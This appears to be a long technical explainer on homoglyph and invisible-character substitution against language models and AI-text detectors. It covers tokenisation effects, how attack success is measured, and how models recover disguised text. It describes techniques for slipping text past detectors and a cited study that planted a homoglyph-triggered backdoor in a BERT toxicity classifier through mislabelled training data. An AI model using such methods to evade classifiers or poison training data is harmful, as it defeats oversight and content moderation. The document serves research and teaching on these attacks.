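# Unicode homoglyph substitution as an attack on language models and as a way to protect students' assignments

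## Look-alike characters and how an attack is measured

Homoglyph substitution replaces characters in a text with others that look the same, or nearly the same, but that computers store under different numbers. The usual example is the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а. A human reader doesn't notice a few such letters, but a program such as a spam filter or a chatbot receives a different string of characters and may process it incorrectly. Some writers use the technique to get text past automatic filters, including AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Computer scientists have also proposed it to teachers as a way to protect homework, since a student who pastes an altered question into a chatbot may get a wrong answer.

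### Characters, code points and glyphs

Nearly all modern software stores text using the Unicode standard. Version 18.0 brought it to 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's release announcement (September 2026). A character is an abstract unit of writing, such as "small Latin a", regardless of how it is drawn. Each character has a number, called its code point, which people write as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal. Small Latin a is U+0061 (97 in decimal), and small Cyrillic а is U+0430 (1,072 in decimal).

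A glyph is the shape that appears on the screen, and a font is a collection of glyphs. A script is a set of letters used to write one or more languages, such as Latin for English and Polish or Cyrillic for Russian and Bulgarian. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, explains that files and memory hold only code points. Software turns these into glyphs when it displays the text. Two words can therefore look identical but have no code points in common. For example, the English word "scope" looks the same as "ѕсоре", in which all five letters are Cyrillic.

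Unicode avoids duplicates within a script. English, French and German share one capital Y, U+0059, even though each language has its own name for the letter. But Unicode gives look-alikes from different scripts separate code points, as with Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron. Whistler (2023) gives several reasons for this in a technical note on the Unicode website. Readers of Latin, Greek and Cyrillic have long regarded them as different scripts. Older encodings also kept them separate, so a merged encoding could not have exchanged data with the systems already in use. Merging them would also have disrupted conversion between capitals and small letters. Latin B, Greek Β and Cyrillic В look alike, but their small forms are b, β and в, so a program with a single merged B would have to identify the language before it could write the small letter. One mobile-phone standard did merge the Greek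 capitals with their Latin look-alikes, and avoided this problem by leaving out small Greek letters.

The duplicates are also permanent, because Unicode never removes or renumbers a character. Defenses against homoglyphs therefore have to be built into the software that handles the text.

How much two characters look alike depends on the font. Unicode does not prescribe exact shapes, and font designers draw Latin a and Cyrillic а alike by convention. In many sans-serif fonts, capital I and lowercase l are the same stroke, while serif fonts clearly distinguish them. Cyrillic п looks very like Latin n in Russian italics but not much like it in upright type. If a font lacks a character, the software may borrow it from another font, which can make the letter stand out. A substitution that nobody notices in the author's word processor may be visible on a reader's phone.

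### Homoglyphs, styled letters and invisible characters

Homoglyph substitution is a perturbation, a small deliberate change to an input that is meant to change a program's output but not how a person reads it. Studies often test it alongside two similar perturbations that behave differently under the standard defences.

Compatibility variants are styled or resized versions of ordinary characters, such as the full-width ａ (U+FF41), which comes from East Asian encodings, and the mathematical sans-serif 𝖺 (U+1D5BA). Unicode includes them because older standards did, or because style carries meaning in a formula. Unicode's data files record which plain letter each of these styled letters corresponds to, but they record no such link between Cyrillic а and Latin a, which are separate letters. Standard software can therefore turn the styled letters back into plain ones through normalisation, the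 conversion of different encodings of a text to one standard form, but this leaves Cyrillic а unchanged.

Invisible characters have no glyph, and an attacker inserts them between letters without replacing anything. Many have legitimate uses. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) in the middle of one word changes its meaning from "names of" to "a letter", because it breaks the join between two letters. Variation selectors, which are also invisible, pick between forms of the preceding character. The Unicode Consortium notes in its announcement that sequences of variation selectors can be used to attack AI applications, and in version 18.0 it recommends that software make their improper uses visible. A program can delete most invisible characters from an English text with little harm to the text. Deleting a Cyrillic а would leave the word missing a letter, so the program has to replace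 it with the correct one.

### From forged domain names to the confusables list

People used look-alike characters to deceive other people before anyone used them against language models. In the summer of 2000 someone registered the domain PayPai.com and wrote it with a capital I at the end, so that it looked like PayPal.com. Techdirt's *Fake PayPal* describes emails that told PayPal users a large sum was waiting for them and linked to the false site, which collected their passwords. PayPal's spokesman Sollitto (2001), in *Apparent spam scam using Paypal*, called the site perhaps the best known of several such sites.

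That trick needed only the English alphabet. By then, internet standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in other alphabets, which would give forgers many more letters to choose from. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned of this in *The Homograph Attack* (2002). ("Homograph" refers here to the whole look-alike name and "homoglyph" to the single character.) They began with a hoax in which a fake page in the style of Bloomberg's news service drove up the shares of PairGain, a technology company, by 31%. They date it to April 2000, but the complaint by the SEC (1999), the US securities regulator, puts it a year earlier. The link to the page showed a bare numerical address, which a careful reader might have distrusted. With a copy of bloomberg.com containing a Russian о or е, the reader would not have had that clue. To show that such a name could be obtained, they legally registered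 a version of microsoft.com with Russian letters in it.

One remedy they suggested was a map of identical letters, which a browser could use to check a new name against names already registered. The Unicode Consortium has published such a map, the confusables list, since 2006. The list is a plain text file that belongs to the Consortium's standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). Each line pairs a character with the character or sequence that represents its look-alike group. For example, one line pairs U+0441, the Cyrillic с, with U+0063, the Latin c. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo counts about 6,565 such mappings. To test whether two names look alike, a program replaces every character with its representative and compares the results, which the standard calls skeletons.

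The list began as several collections. Contributors ran programs over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and volunteers, including native readers of different scripts, sent in their own lists. The editors then examined the candidates in common fonts, especially those that operating systems use in menus and address bars, and dropped pairs that were always distinct at ordinary sizes. Finally, they made the list transitive, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, X and Z also count as confusable. This makes the list quick to use but lets in some odd pairs. The dotless ı and the ordinary i are included because they look the same under an accent, though readers can tell them apart without one.

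The list is therefore a good source of candidate substitutes, but it doesn't guarantee that a reader will miss the change. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* is meant to protect names and addresses, but an attacker can just as easily use the list to look up substitutes for any letter. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a study of how writers can hide their authorship, describes an author who replaces every lowercase e with a random choice from more than twenty look-alikes.

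### Two uses against language models

In the teacher's version, the altered text is a question and the target is a chatbot. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, want to deter cheating because catching it afterwards is unreliable and a false accusation can be traumatic for a student. Their method depends mainly on the assumption that students copy the question and paste it into the chatbot unchanged, which they call the lazy student model. A student who retypes the question replaces the look-alike characters with ordinary letters without knowing they were there.

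In the writer's version, the altered text is a finished essay, post or email, and the target is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as "spam" or "written by AI". The writer doesn't need a careless person to enter the text, because the platform or school feeds it into the classifier itself.

Researchers call both uses attacks, even when the attacker is a teacher protecting a course. The two uses are difficult in different ways. A teacher does not know which chatbot a student will open, so one altered question has to work against several, but almost any wrong answer will do. A writer may face a single known detector and can test drafts against it, but succeeds only if the detector passes a text it should have flagged.

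### Four ways to count a success

The usual figure for the strength of an attack is its attack success rate. For a model that answers questions or sorts texts, a sensible definition starts from the inputs that the model got right before anyone changed them:

attack success rate = (inputs answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it) ÷ (inputs answered correctly before the change)

The denominator excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. If a chatbot fails on 30 of 100 unaltered problems, a teacher who counts every wrong answer after the substitution will include failures that the homoglyphs did not cause.

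Studies also report three other quantities, sometimes under the same name. The fall in accuracy is the share of all inputs answered correctly before the change minus the share answered correctly after it. This is a net figure, so an answer that the change corrects offsets one that it makes wrong. Detector recall is the share of the texts a detector should flag that it does flag. "Failed within k attempts" is the share of inputs for which at least one of k altered versions causes a failure. The example below again counts only inputs that were judged correctly before the change.

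Suppose a detector is given 20 essays, ten written by a language model and ten by students. It correctly flags eight of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags two of the students', so it classifies 16 correctly. Someone then swaps letters for look-alikes in all 20 essays, which happens to make the detector more likely to label them human. Four of the eight machine-written essays it had caught now pass as human, and the two students' essays are no longer flagged. The attacker then makes two more versions of each essay with different letters swapped, and the other four machine-written essays it had caught each pass as human in one or the other.

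| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, first version | 4 of the 16 essays first judged correctly | 25% |
| Fall in accuracy, first version | from 16 of 20 to 14 of 20 | 10 percentage points |
| Detector recall, first version | 4 of 10 machine-written essays flagged | 40% |
| Failed within three attempts | 8 of the 16 essays first judged correctly | 50% |

All four figures are correct. The fall in accuracy looks harmless because the two cleared students offset half of the newly missed machine-written essays. Recall looks much worse, partly because the detector had already missed two machine-written essays before any substitution. If the writer may submit whichever of the three versions evades the detector, recall drops to zero.

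Two of the measures sometimes agree. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector that caught every machine-written sample in its original form and 59% after 20% of the characters were substituted. The attack success rate was the remaining 41%, but the two figures add up to 100% only because the detector caught every sample before the attack.

Repeated attempts distort measurements of an attack the most. If each altered version of a question fools a chatbot with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, that chance is 67% within five attempts and 93% within twelve. Alexander and colleagues report how many attempts each question needed, with a maximum of five for ChatGPT and twelve for Gemini, which is different from the success rate of a single attempt. A teacher can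 fairly make several attempts before handing out the homework, since students will see only the version that worked. But a chatbot's answers can vary, so a version that worked once may have worked by luck. The teacher needs to know how often the chosen version fails to fool the chatbot when someone pastes it in again.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the general case in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using attempts to get forbidden answers out of chatbots as their example. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and consider a comparison of two rates sound if both estimate comparable probabilities and do so validly. They liken the usual mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing a best-of-several rate with a single-try rate makes the same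 error.

Any success rate for homoglyphs should also come with the perturbation budget and the judge. The perturbation budget is the largest number of changes the attacker may make to a text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, 13% of samples escaped detection when about 15 characters had changed, and 41% when about 60 had. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A detector's verdict is easy to score, but a chatbot's reply can be harder. The chatbot may say that one symbol looks garbled, guess what it should be and use that guess to solve the problem correctly. Two graders could reasonably disagree about whether that attack succeeded.

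## How a swapped character changes the tokens a model receives

A chatbot can recover a disguised letter only if some trace of the letter reaches the underlying model. The text first passes through a tokeniser, a program that cuts it into tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. Most current tokenisers pass on an unexpected Cyrillic а in an unusual form, but an older one may discard the whole word containing it.

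### From letters to vectors

If someone replaces the first a in "paypal" with the Cyrillic а, the result, "pаypal", looks the same on screen but takes up one more byte in memory.

| | p | a | y | p | a | l | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code points | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+0079 | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+006C | 6 characters |
| Original bytes | 70 | 61 | 79 | 70 | 61 | 6C | 6 bytes |
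| Altered code points | U+0070 | **U+0430** | U+0079 | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+006C | 6 characters |
| Altered bytes | 70 | **D0 B0** | 79 | 70 | 61 | 6C | 7 bytes |

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits. The usual rule for turning code points into bytes is UTF-8, which 98.5% of websites used in 2025, according to Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation marks take one byte each. Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF, which include the ordinary Greek and Cyrillic letters, take two. In binary, U+0430 is 10000110000. UTF-8 splits these eleven digits into a group of five and a group of six, then writes 110 before the first group and 10 before the second. The results, 11010000 and 10110000, are D0 and B0 in hexadecimal. (The full-width ａ takes three bytes and the mathematical 𝖺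 takes four.)

The tokeniser then groups the bytes into tokens. Most current tokenisers use some form of byte-pair encoding. In training, as *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes it, the method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large collection of text. It might merge p and a into "pa", then later "pa" and y into "pay", and it continues until the vocabulary holds many thousands of common words and word parts. To tokenise new text, the program applies the same merges in the order it learned them. If "paypal" was common enough in the training text, all six of its bytes end up in one token.

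The token for "paypal" stands for the exact byte sequence 70 61 79 70 61 6C, which does not occur in the seven bytes of "pаypal". The tokenizer can't form "pa" at the start of the altered word because the byte after 70 is now D0, so it can't form "pay" either. This leaves a p, a Cyrillic letter and the fragment "ypal", which is rare in English words and probably has no token of its own. A plausible result is p, а, yp, al, though this split is schematic and the real one differs from model to model.

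Before merging, many tokenisers split text at spaces and wherever letters meet digits or punctuation. This step doesn't split a word where a Cyrillic а replaces a Latin a, since both are letters.

Two look-alike strings are different sequences of bytes. Firestone and colleagues conclude from this that every tokeniser will treat them differently, but there are exceptions. A tokeniser that normalises text first may turn a full-width ａ into an ordinary a before splitting the text into tokens. Two different words can also become the same token if the tokeniser recognises neither.

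Each token has a number that does not reflect its spelling. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) lists "a" as token 64, "aa" as 7252 and "aaa" as 46071 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model uses the number to find a row in its embedding table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). The row is a vector, a list of values learned during training, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

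The model learns its vector for Cyrillic а mostly from languages such as Russian, where the letter on its own is a word meaning "and" or "but". The model therefore receives a vector for p, one for a Russian letter and two for word fragments, instead of one vector associated with online payments. None of these vectors records what the characters look like. If the model connects the two kinds of a, it learned the connection from training text in which people mixed them up or discussed them.

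### What tokenisers do with characters they lack

No vocabulary has an entry for every Unicode character. When a character is missing, the tokeniser can stop with an error, drop the character or replace it. The designs below all replace it, but they differ in how much information about the original character they preserve.

**WordPiece** is the tokeniser of BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that many text classifiers build on. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remainder. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "johanson", which may become "johan" and "son". In another example, the paper uses a toy vocabulary with no piece for z. Given the string "abcz", the tokeniser matches a, b and c but fails at z, so it discards those pieces and outputs a single unknown token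 for the whole string.

Swapping the first "a" in "paypal" for a Cyrillic "а" can remove the whole word from the model's input. If the WordPiece vocabulary has no piece for that letter inside a word, the tokenizer replaces all six letters with a single unknown token. Every such word gets the same token number, so the model can distinguish a disguised "paypal" from a disguised "banana" only by using the rest of the sentence. If the vocabulary does include the Cyrillic letter, WordPiece can split the word into pieces without losing any letters.

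**Byte-level byte-pair encoding** avoids unknown tokens by starting its vocabulary with all 256 possible bytes. It can still represent a character that has no token of its own as separate bytes. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) traces the method's widespread use to two papers from 2019, one of which introduced GPT-2. According to Firestone and colleagues, OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3 all use it.

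Tokenisers rarely split common Cyrillic letters into separate bytes. Firestone and colleagues show that Qwen3 splits the Serbian words "Град градила" ("the city was built") into Г, рад, г (with the space before it), рад and ила, keeping the two bytes of each letter together. The Cyrillic а in "pаypal", however, has no Cyrillic neighbours, so it can't be part of a longer token such as "рад" and probably becomes a token by itself.

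**SentencePiece with byte fallback** produces a similar result, but SentencePiece, a software library, starts by building a vocabulary from whole characters. By default it replaces anything unfamiliar with an unknown token, according to *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023), a paper on the tokeniser of a Swedish-built model. Developers can instead switch on byte fallback, which adds single bytes to the vocabulary for spelling out characters it lacks. The GPT-SW3 team did so and set the character coverage to 0.9999, so that only the rarest characters are spelt out in bytes. Llama 1 and 2, the early Mistral models and the first three generations of Google's Gemma also use byte fallback.

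Firestone and colleagues give an example from Gemma 3. A medieval Slavonic manuscript spells the word for "many-eyed" with ꙮ, a letter made of several eyes that occurs nowhere else. Gemma's tokeniser turns ꙮ into three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE, but keeps the groups of letters on either side, "ного" and "чит", as ordinary tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) points out that merges don't cross a character in byte form. Byte-level tokenisers don't have this restriction, and some of their tokens hold only part of a character.

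The table shows schematic results for "pаypal" when the vocabulary lacks Cyrillic а.

| Design | Tokens the model receives | What happens to the character |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | one unknown token | Lost, together with the rest of the word |
| Byte-level byte-pair encoding | p, D0, B0, yp, al | Rewritten in rarer tokens |
| SentencePiece with byte fallback | p, D0, B0, yp, al | Rewritten in rarer tokens |

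Most popular language models can now fall back to bytes in some way, according to *Beyond Perplexity* (2026). How often they need this depends on the script. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran web text in 33 languages through the tokenisers of three recent models and counted the tokens that were single bytes of a split character. The rows below cover languages whose alphabets contain many homoglyphs of English letters.

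| Language of the text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Ukrainian | 0.060% | 0.057% | 5.62% |
| Greek | 0.51% | 2.60% | 5.77% |
| Armenian | 9.84% | 81.5% | 90.7% |

All three models therefore almost certainly receive a Cyrillic о as a whole letter, but an Armenian օ, which looks much the same, may arrive as two bytes. The Ukrainian row suggests that coverage can vary even within one script. Ukrainian uses the Cyrillic і that resembles Latin i, but modern Russian doesn't, so a tokeniser built mainly on Russian may lack it.

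However, these models are trained on many byte tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Qwen3.8's training text contained the typical byte of this kind about 19 million times per trillion tokens. Qwen's developers have not published the training data, so the estimate comes from public text and assumed proportions of languages and subjects. The lengths of the vectors in the model's embedding table, which tend to grow with use, give a figure within a factor of four of that estimate. Only the 13 bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 showed no sign of training. A model may still have learned little about what a rare combination of bytes means, even if each byte was common in its training text.

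### Why older results are a poor guide

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested translation systems, search engines and other language software. It found that one imperceptible change, such as a homoglyph or an invisible character, could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that three could break most of them.

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced three characters at a time in a short insult with homoglyphs and ran the result through BERT's tokeniser. Swaps at the start of the sentence turned "you" into an unknown token, and swaps in the middle did the same to "donkey". After swaps at the end, a word that BERT normally splits into two pieces became a single unknown token.

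They used this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that a model learns from doctored training examples. They put homoglyphs into some toxic comments, labelled those comments harmless and added them to the training data of a BERT classifier. The classifier learned to treat the unknown token as a sign that a comment was harmless. When the doctored comments made up 3% of the training data, the backdoor worked in 83.7% of trials with one swapped character at the front and in 98.7% with three swapped characters. With three swaps, it still worked in 97.9% of trials when only 87 comments, 0.3% of the data, were doctored. These figures show how easily a model learns to notice an unknown token. They don't measure how often a homoglyph fools a model that hasn't been tampered with, which is the kind a teacher or an essay writer deals with.

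Failures caused by unknown tokens do not predict how a current chatbot will behave. If a tokeniser replaces "pаypal" with an unknown token, the letters are lost, and even a more capable model can only guess the word from the rest of the sentence. A byte-based tokeniser preserves the five Latin letters and the Cyrillic one in order, so a model that knows enough about spelling can work out the word. Current models are fairly good at reading words in pieces. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of school mathematics problems when every character was a separate token, compared with 94.1% with normal tokens.

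A study's tokeniser matters more than its date, since GPT-2 already had a byte-level tokeniser in 2019 and some classifiers in use today still build on BERT. Even the tokeniser's design doesn't reliably predict how much homoglyphs will affect a model. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenisers, and homoglyphs in English questions lowered accuracy by 11% on average, relative to the unaltered questions. The model with multilingual BERT's tokeniser, which can produce unknown tokens, lost only 8%, while one with a byte-level tokeniser lost 28%. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary probably includes the common Cyrillic letters, so it would seldom need the unknown token. The test also started from only 40 English questions, so a gap of a few points between two models may reflect just one or two answers.

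### More tokens for the same text

With a byte-based tokeniser, swapping characters usually increases the number of tokens in a text without changing its visible length. In the schematic split, "Paypal" went from one token to four, or to five if the Cyrillic letter breaks into bytes. Creo and Pudasaini (2024) explain in *SilverSpeak*, a study of how homoglyphs affect AI-text detectors, that the text used to build tokenisers rarely mixes alphabets within a word. The tokeniser therefore never learned a long piece that matches the altered word. WordPiece can instead reduce the number of tokens, as when BERT's tokeniser turned two pieces into one unknown token.

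Swapping a small share of characters affects a much larger share of tokens, because each token covers several characters. If every letter has a 10% chance of being a homoglyph, a six-letter token has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of containing at least one. In one example from Creo and Pudasaini, changing 10% of the characters changed the tokenisation 70% of the time.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen tokenisers on ordinary text. Thirteen needed between 1.14 and 1.75 tokens per English word, while the fourteenth, which treats every byte as a token, needed 4.40. Breaking every word into single letters would therefore make an English text roughly two and a half to four times as long in tokens. If the letters came from a script that the vocabulary lacks, each would need two or more bytes and the text would grow further.

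Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so the person who pastes in the altered text pays more for the same words. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) examines the wider problem that one text can have several prices depending on how a tokeniser splits it. The model also takes longer to run, because it does a fixed amount of work for each token and compares each token with the ones before it. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A longer text also uses more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. These effects are small for a homework question with two or three swapped characters, which gains only a few tokens. Heavy substitution adds more to the price and running time, and it also makes the answers less accurate. In *Antares-Smaug*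 (2026), the share of right answers lost rose almost in step with the number of tokens.

Newer vocabularies encode Cyrillic text in fewer tokens but help less with swapped letters. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives a Russian sentence about buying a train ticket that takes 28 tokens in GPT-4 and 14 in GPT-5. Much of such a reduction comes from tokens that cover longer strings of Russian letters, and these tokens can't encode a single Cyrillic letter surrounded by Latin ones.

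### Why a digit is harder to restore than a letter

In "pаypal", the other five letters leave little doubt about the replaced one, and even less if the sentence also mentions an account or a payment. A number has no spelling to check against, so if someone disguises the second digit of 1337, the remaining digits fit 1037, 1137 and eight other numbers equally well.

Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. An ideal reader would judge each candidate for the original character like this:

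P(original | context, substitute) ∝ P(original | context) × P(substitute | original)

The first factor on the right is how well the candidate fits the surrounding text. The second is how likely a writer is to use this substitute for that candidate, which depends mostly on how alike they look. When the substitute appears inside a word, the first factor is nearly enough to identify the original letter, so the model can recover it without having learned anything about the substitute. In a number, the first factor is often about the same for all ten digits, so to recover a 7, the model must have learned from its training text that the substitute resembles a 7.

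Tokenisers split numbers in different ways, so the effect of a swapped digit depends on the tokeniser. Some learn the pieces from their training text, with arbitrary results. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows one that gives 127 a single token but splits 677 and 804 in two. GPT-4's tokeniser groups digits in threes, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, while Qwen's makes every digit a separate token. If the first 3 were replaced with the Cyrillic capital З, which looks similar, GPT-4's tokeniser would produce 1, З and 37, because it also splits text where digits meet letters. Neither of the original tokens would remain. Qwen's would keep 1, 3 and 7 and change only one token, though the intact digits don't reveal the missing one.

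Context can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Alexander and colleagues took a textbook exercise about the product of a rational number x and an irrational number y, and changed x to 7x. They replaced the 7 with a look-alike that Gemini had failed to identify when they asked about it directly. ChatGPT left out the 7 and answered with a proof about x times y, as in the familiar exercise.

Some digits are easy to restore, such as the 7 in "a week has 7 days" or a digit that the question repeats in words. Some letters are as hard to restore as most digits, such as a variable in a formula or a character in a password, because the neighbouring characters give no clue.

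## How language models recover disguised text, and when they fail

A chatbot that receives "pаypal" as p, а, yp and al must recognize that these four tokens spell a company's name. Current models usually succeed, because they have learned a lot about which letters their tokens contain and because they join the pieces of a word early in their processing. Some also write out a clean copy of the text before they answer. Models fail more often when the disguise covers most of the text, or when it hides a character that can't be inferred from the rest.

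### How a model learns to spell

A language model receives only token numbers in training, so nothing directly shows it that "cat" contains an a. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, found that models learn this anyway. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to decide from a token's vector whether the token contains a particular letter. Half of the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50%. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the test with tokens of matched length. The probe scored 84.0% on GPT-J (a public model from 2021), 75.5% on GPT-2 and 67.1% on BERT. Kaushal and Mahowald had reported a score of about 94 for GPT-J, but Sato and Sasano point out that this covers only the letter z.

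Language models gain some of their knowledge of spelling because tokenisers split words inconsistently. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, whose tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words occur in similar sentences but share no token, so a model can relate them more easily if it has learned how all three tokens are spelled. Grammar also helps. About 12% of American English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises an adverb can predict that it probably contains a y. Rare tokens were no harder to probe than common ones.

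Sato and Sasano also trained small models on altered text. When they replaced every token with a fixed random string, which preserves the grammar but breaks the link between spelling and meaning, the probe's score fell from 66.7% to 53.8%. On ordinary text, it scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more. A model encodes the spelling of short tokens most reliably, which helps it read disguised words because a swapped character breaks a word into short tokens.

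### How the pieces become a word

Language models get plenty of practice with awkwardly split words from ordinary text. For example, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to work out the word's meaning from the combination.

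In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for where in a model a word split into several tokens is recognised as a whole. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token. The researchers took words that have their own token, fed them to Llama 2 in two to five pieces, and checked after each layer whether the vector at the last piece was closest to that of the whole word. This was true in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. The figure fell to 66% when they added typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. A homoglyph is probably more like a typo than a simple split, since it splits the word and also removes one of its letters.

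Llama 2 joins the pieces in two steps, according to Busigin and Pinter (2026) in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. In the second of its 32 layers, the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The part of the layer that works on each token separately then combines this signal with the last piece. Eleven other models work in much the same way, though some spread the process over more layers.

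The mechanism fails for some splits. When Busigin and Pinter cut "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted much the same next words as for the whole word, such as "technology". When they cut it into "advance" and "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", as though the d were the start of "draft" or "diet". The damage from a homoglyph may therefore depend on where it breaks the word, even among swaps that look equally harmless to a reader.

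Zheng and colleagues tested how well three chatbot models handle broken tokens by giving them the questions from 20 standard tests with every character as a separate token. Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness also varies with the language of the text.

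These models seem to read an oddly split word as a misspelt one. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelt and the other correctly spelt but oddly split, and asked which was wrong. It did little better than chance, although it could repeat 92% of oddly split words correctly. The base version of the model, which has only learned to continue text, did about as well on both tests but wrote nonsense when it had to answer oddly split questions. One base model's reply began "I aam glade tio hear", apparently because it read the question as misspelt and continued in the same style. Further training on questions and answers, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, removes most of this problem because the model learns to reply fluently however badly the user spells.

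Larger models lose little accuracy when every character is a separate token. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues tested models this way on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. (The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of learned values.)

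### An invisible character after every letter

To discourage cheating in online exams, Zhuo and colleagues insert one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, including spaces and punctuation. They draw these characters at random from Unicode's 256 variation selectors. The candidate sees an ordinary question, but anyone who copies it into a chatbot also copies the invisible characters. With one insertion per character, the word "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are noise.

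The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the problem at length before it answers.

| Model | Unaltered | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
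| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, but the family mattered even more. Llama 3.1 70B had done well with single-character tokens but lost nearly all its accuracy after one insertion per character, so most of the damage must come from the inserted noise rather than the broken tokens. On 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese contest site, three insertions cut DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 40.8 and Qwen3-30B's, with reasoning, from 53.2 to 0.8. Using this method in an exam would therefore make some chatbots almost useless for cheating but leave others quite useful.

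Irregular noise did more harm than regular noise. Qwen3-30B without reasoning solved 67.1% of the problems when all the inserted characters were the same, but only about 2% when they came from the full set of 256. It solved 43.4% with exactly one insertion after each character, but 25.8% when the number of insertions varied randomly between zero and two, even though the average amount of noise was the same.

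Longer prompts also reduced accuracy on disguised text. When Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background before the problems, accuracy on clean text hardly changed. But with one insertion per character, the longest background cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3% with reasoning, and from 43.4% to 5.2% without it. The model did better on a Chinese translation of the problems, probably because each Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter.

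Visible noise generally reduced accuracy more than invisible noise. Oddly, inserting one capital A after each character cut accuracy to 3.2%, lower than inserting two. The tokeniser had merged many of the As with neighbouring letters into misleading tokens, and the anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced it to keep every character separate. A Cyrillic letter among Latin ones seldom merges with its neighbours in this way.

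### Writing out a clean copy

Some models write out a repaired copy of the text in their replies. With one insertion per character and no reasoning mode, 22.4% of Qwen3-30B's replies included a correct clean copy of the problem, and 93% of those replies reached the right answer. Another 44.9% included a faulty copy, and 28% of those were right. The remaining 32.7% had no copy, and 33% of those were right, so replies with a faulty copy did no better than replies without one.

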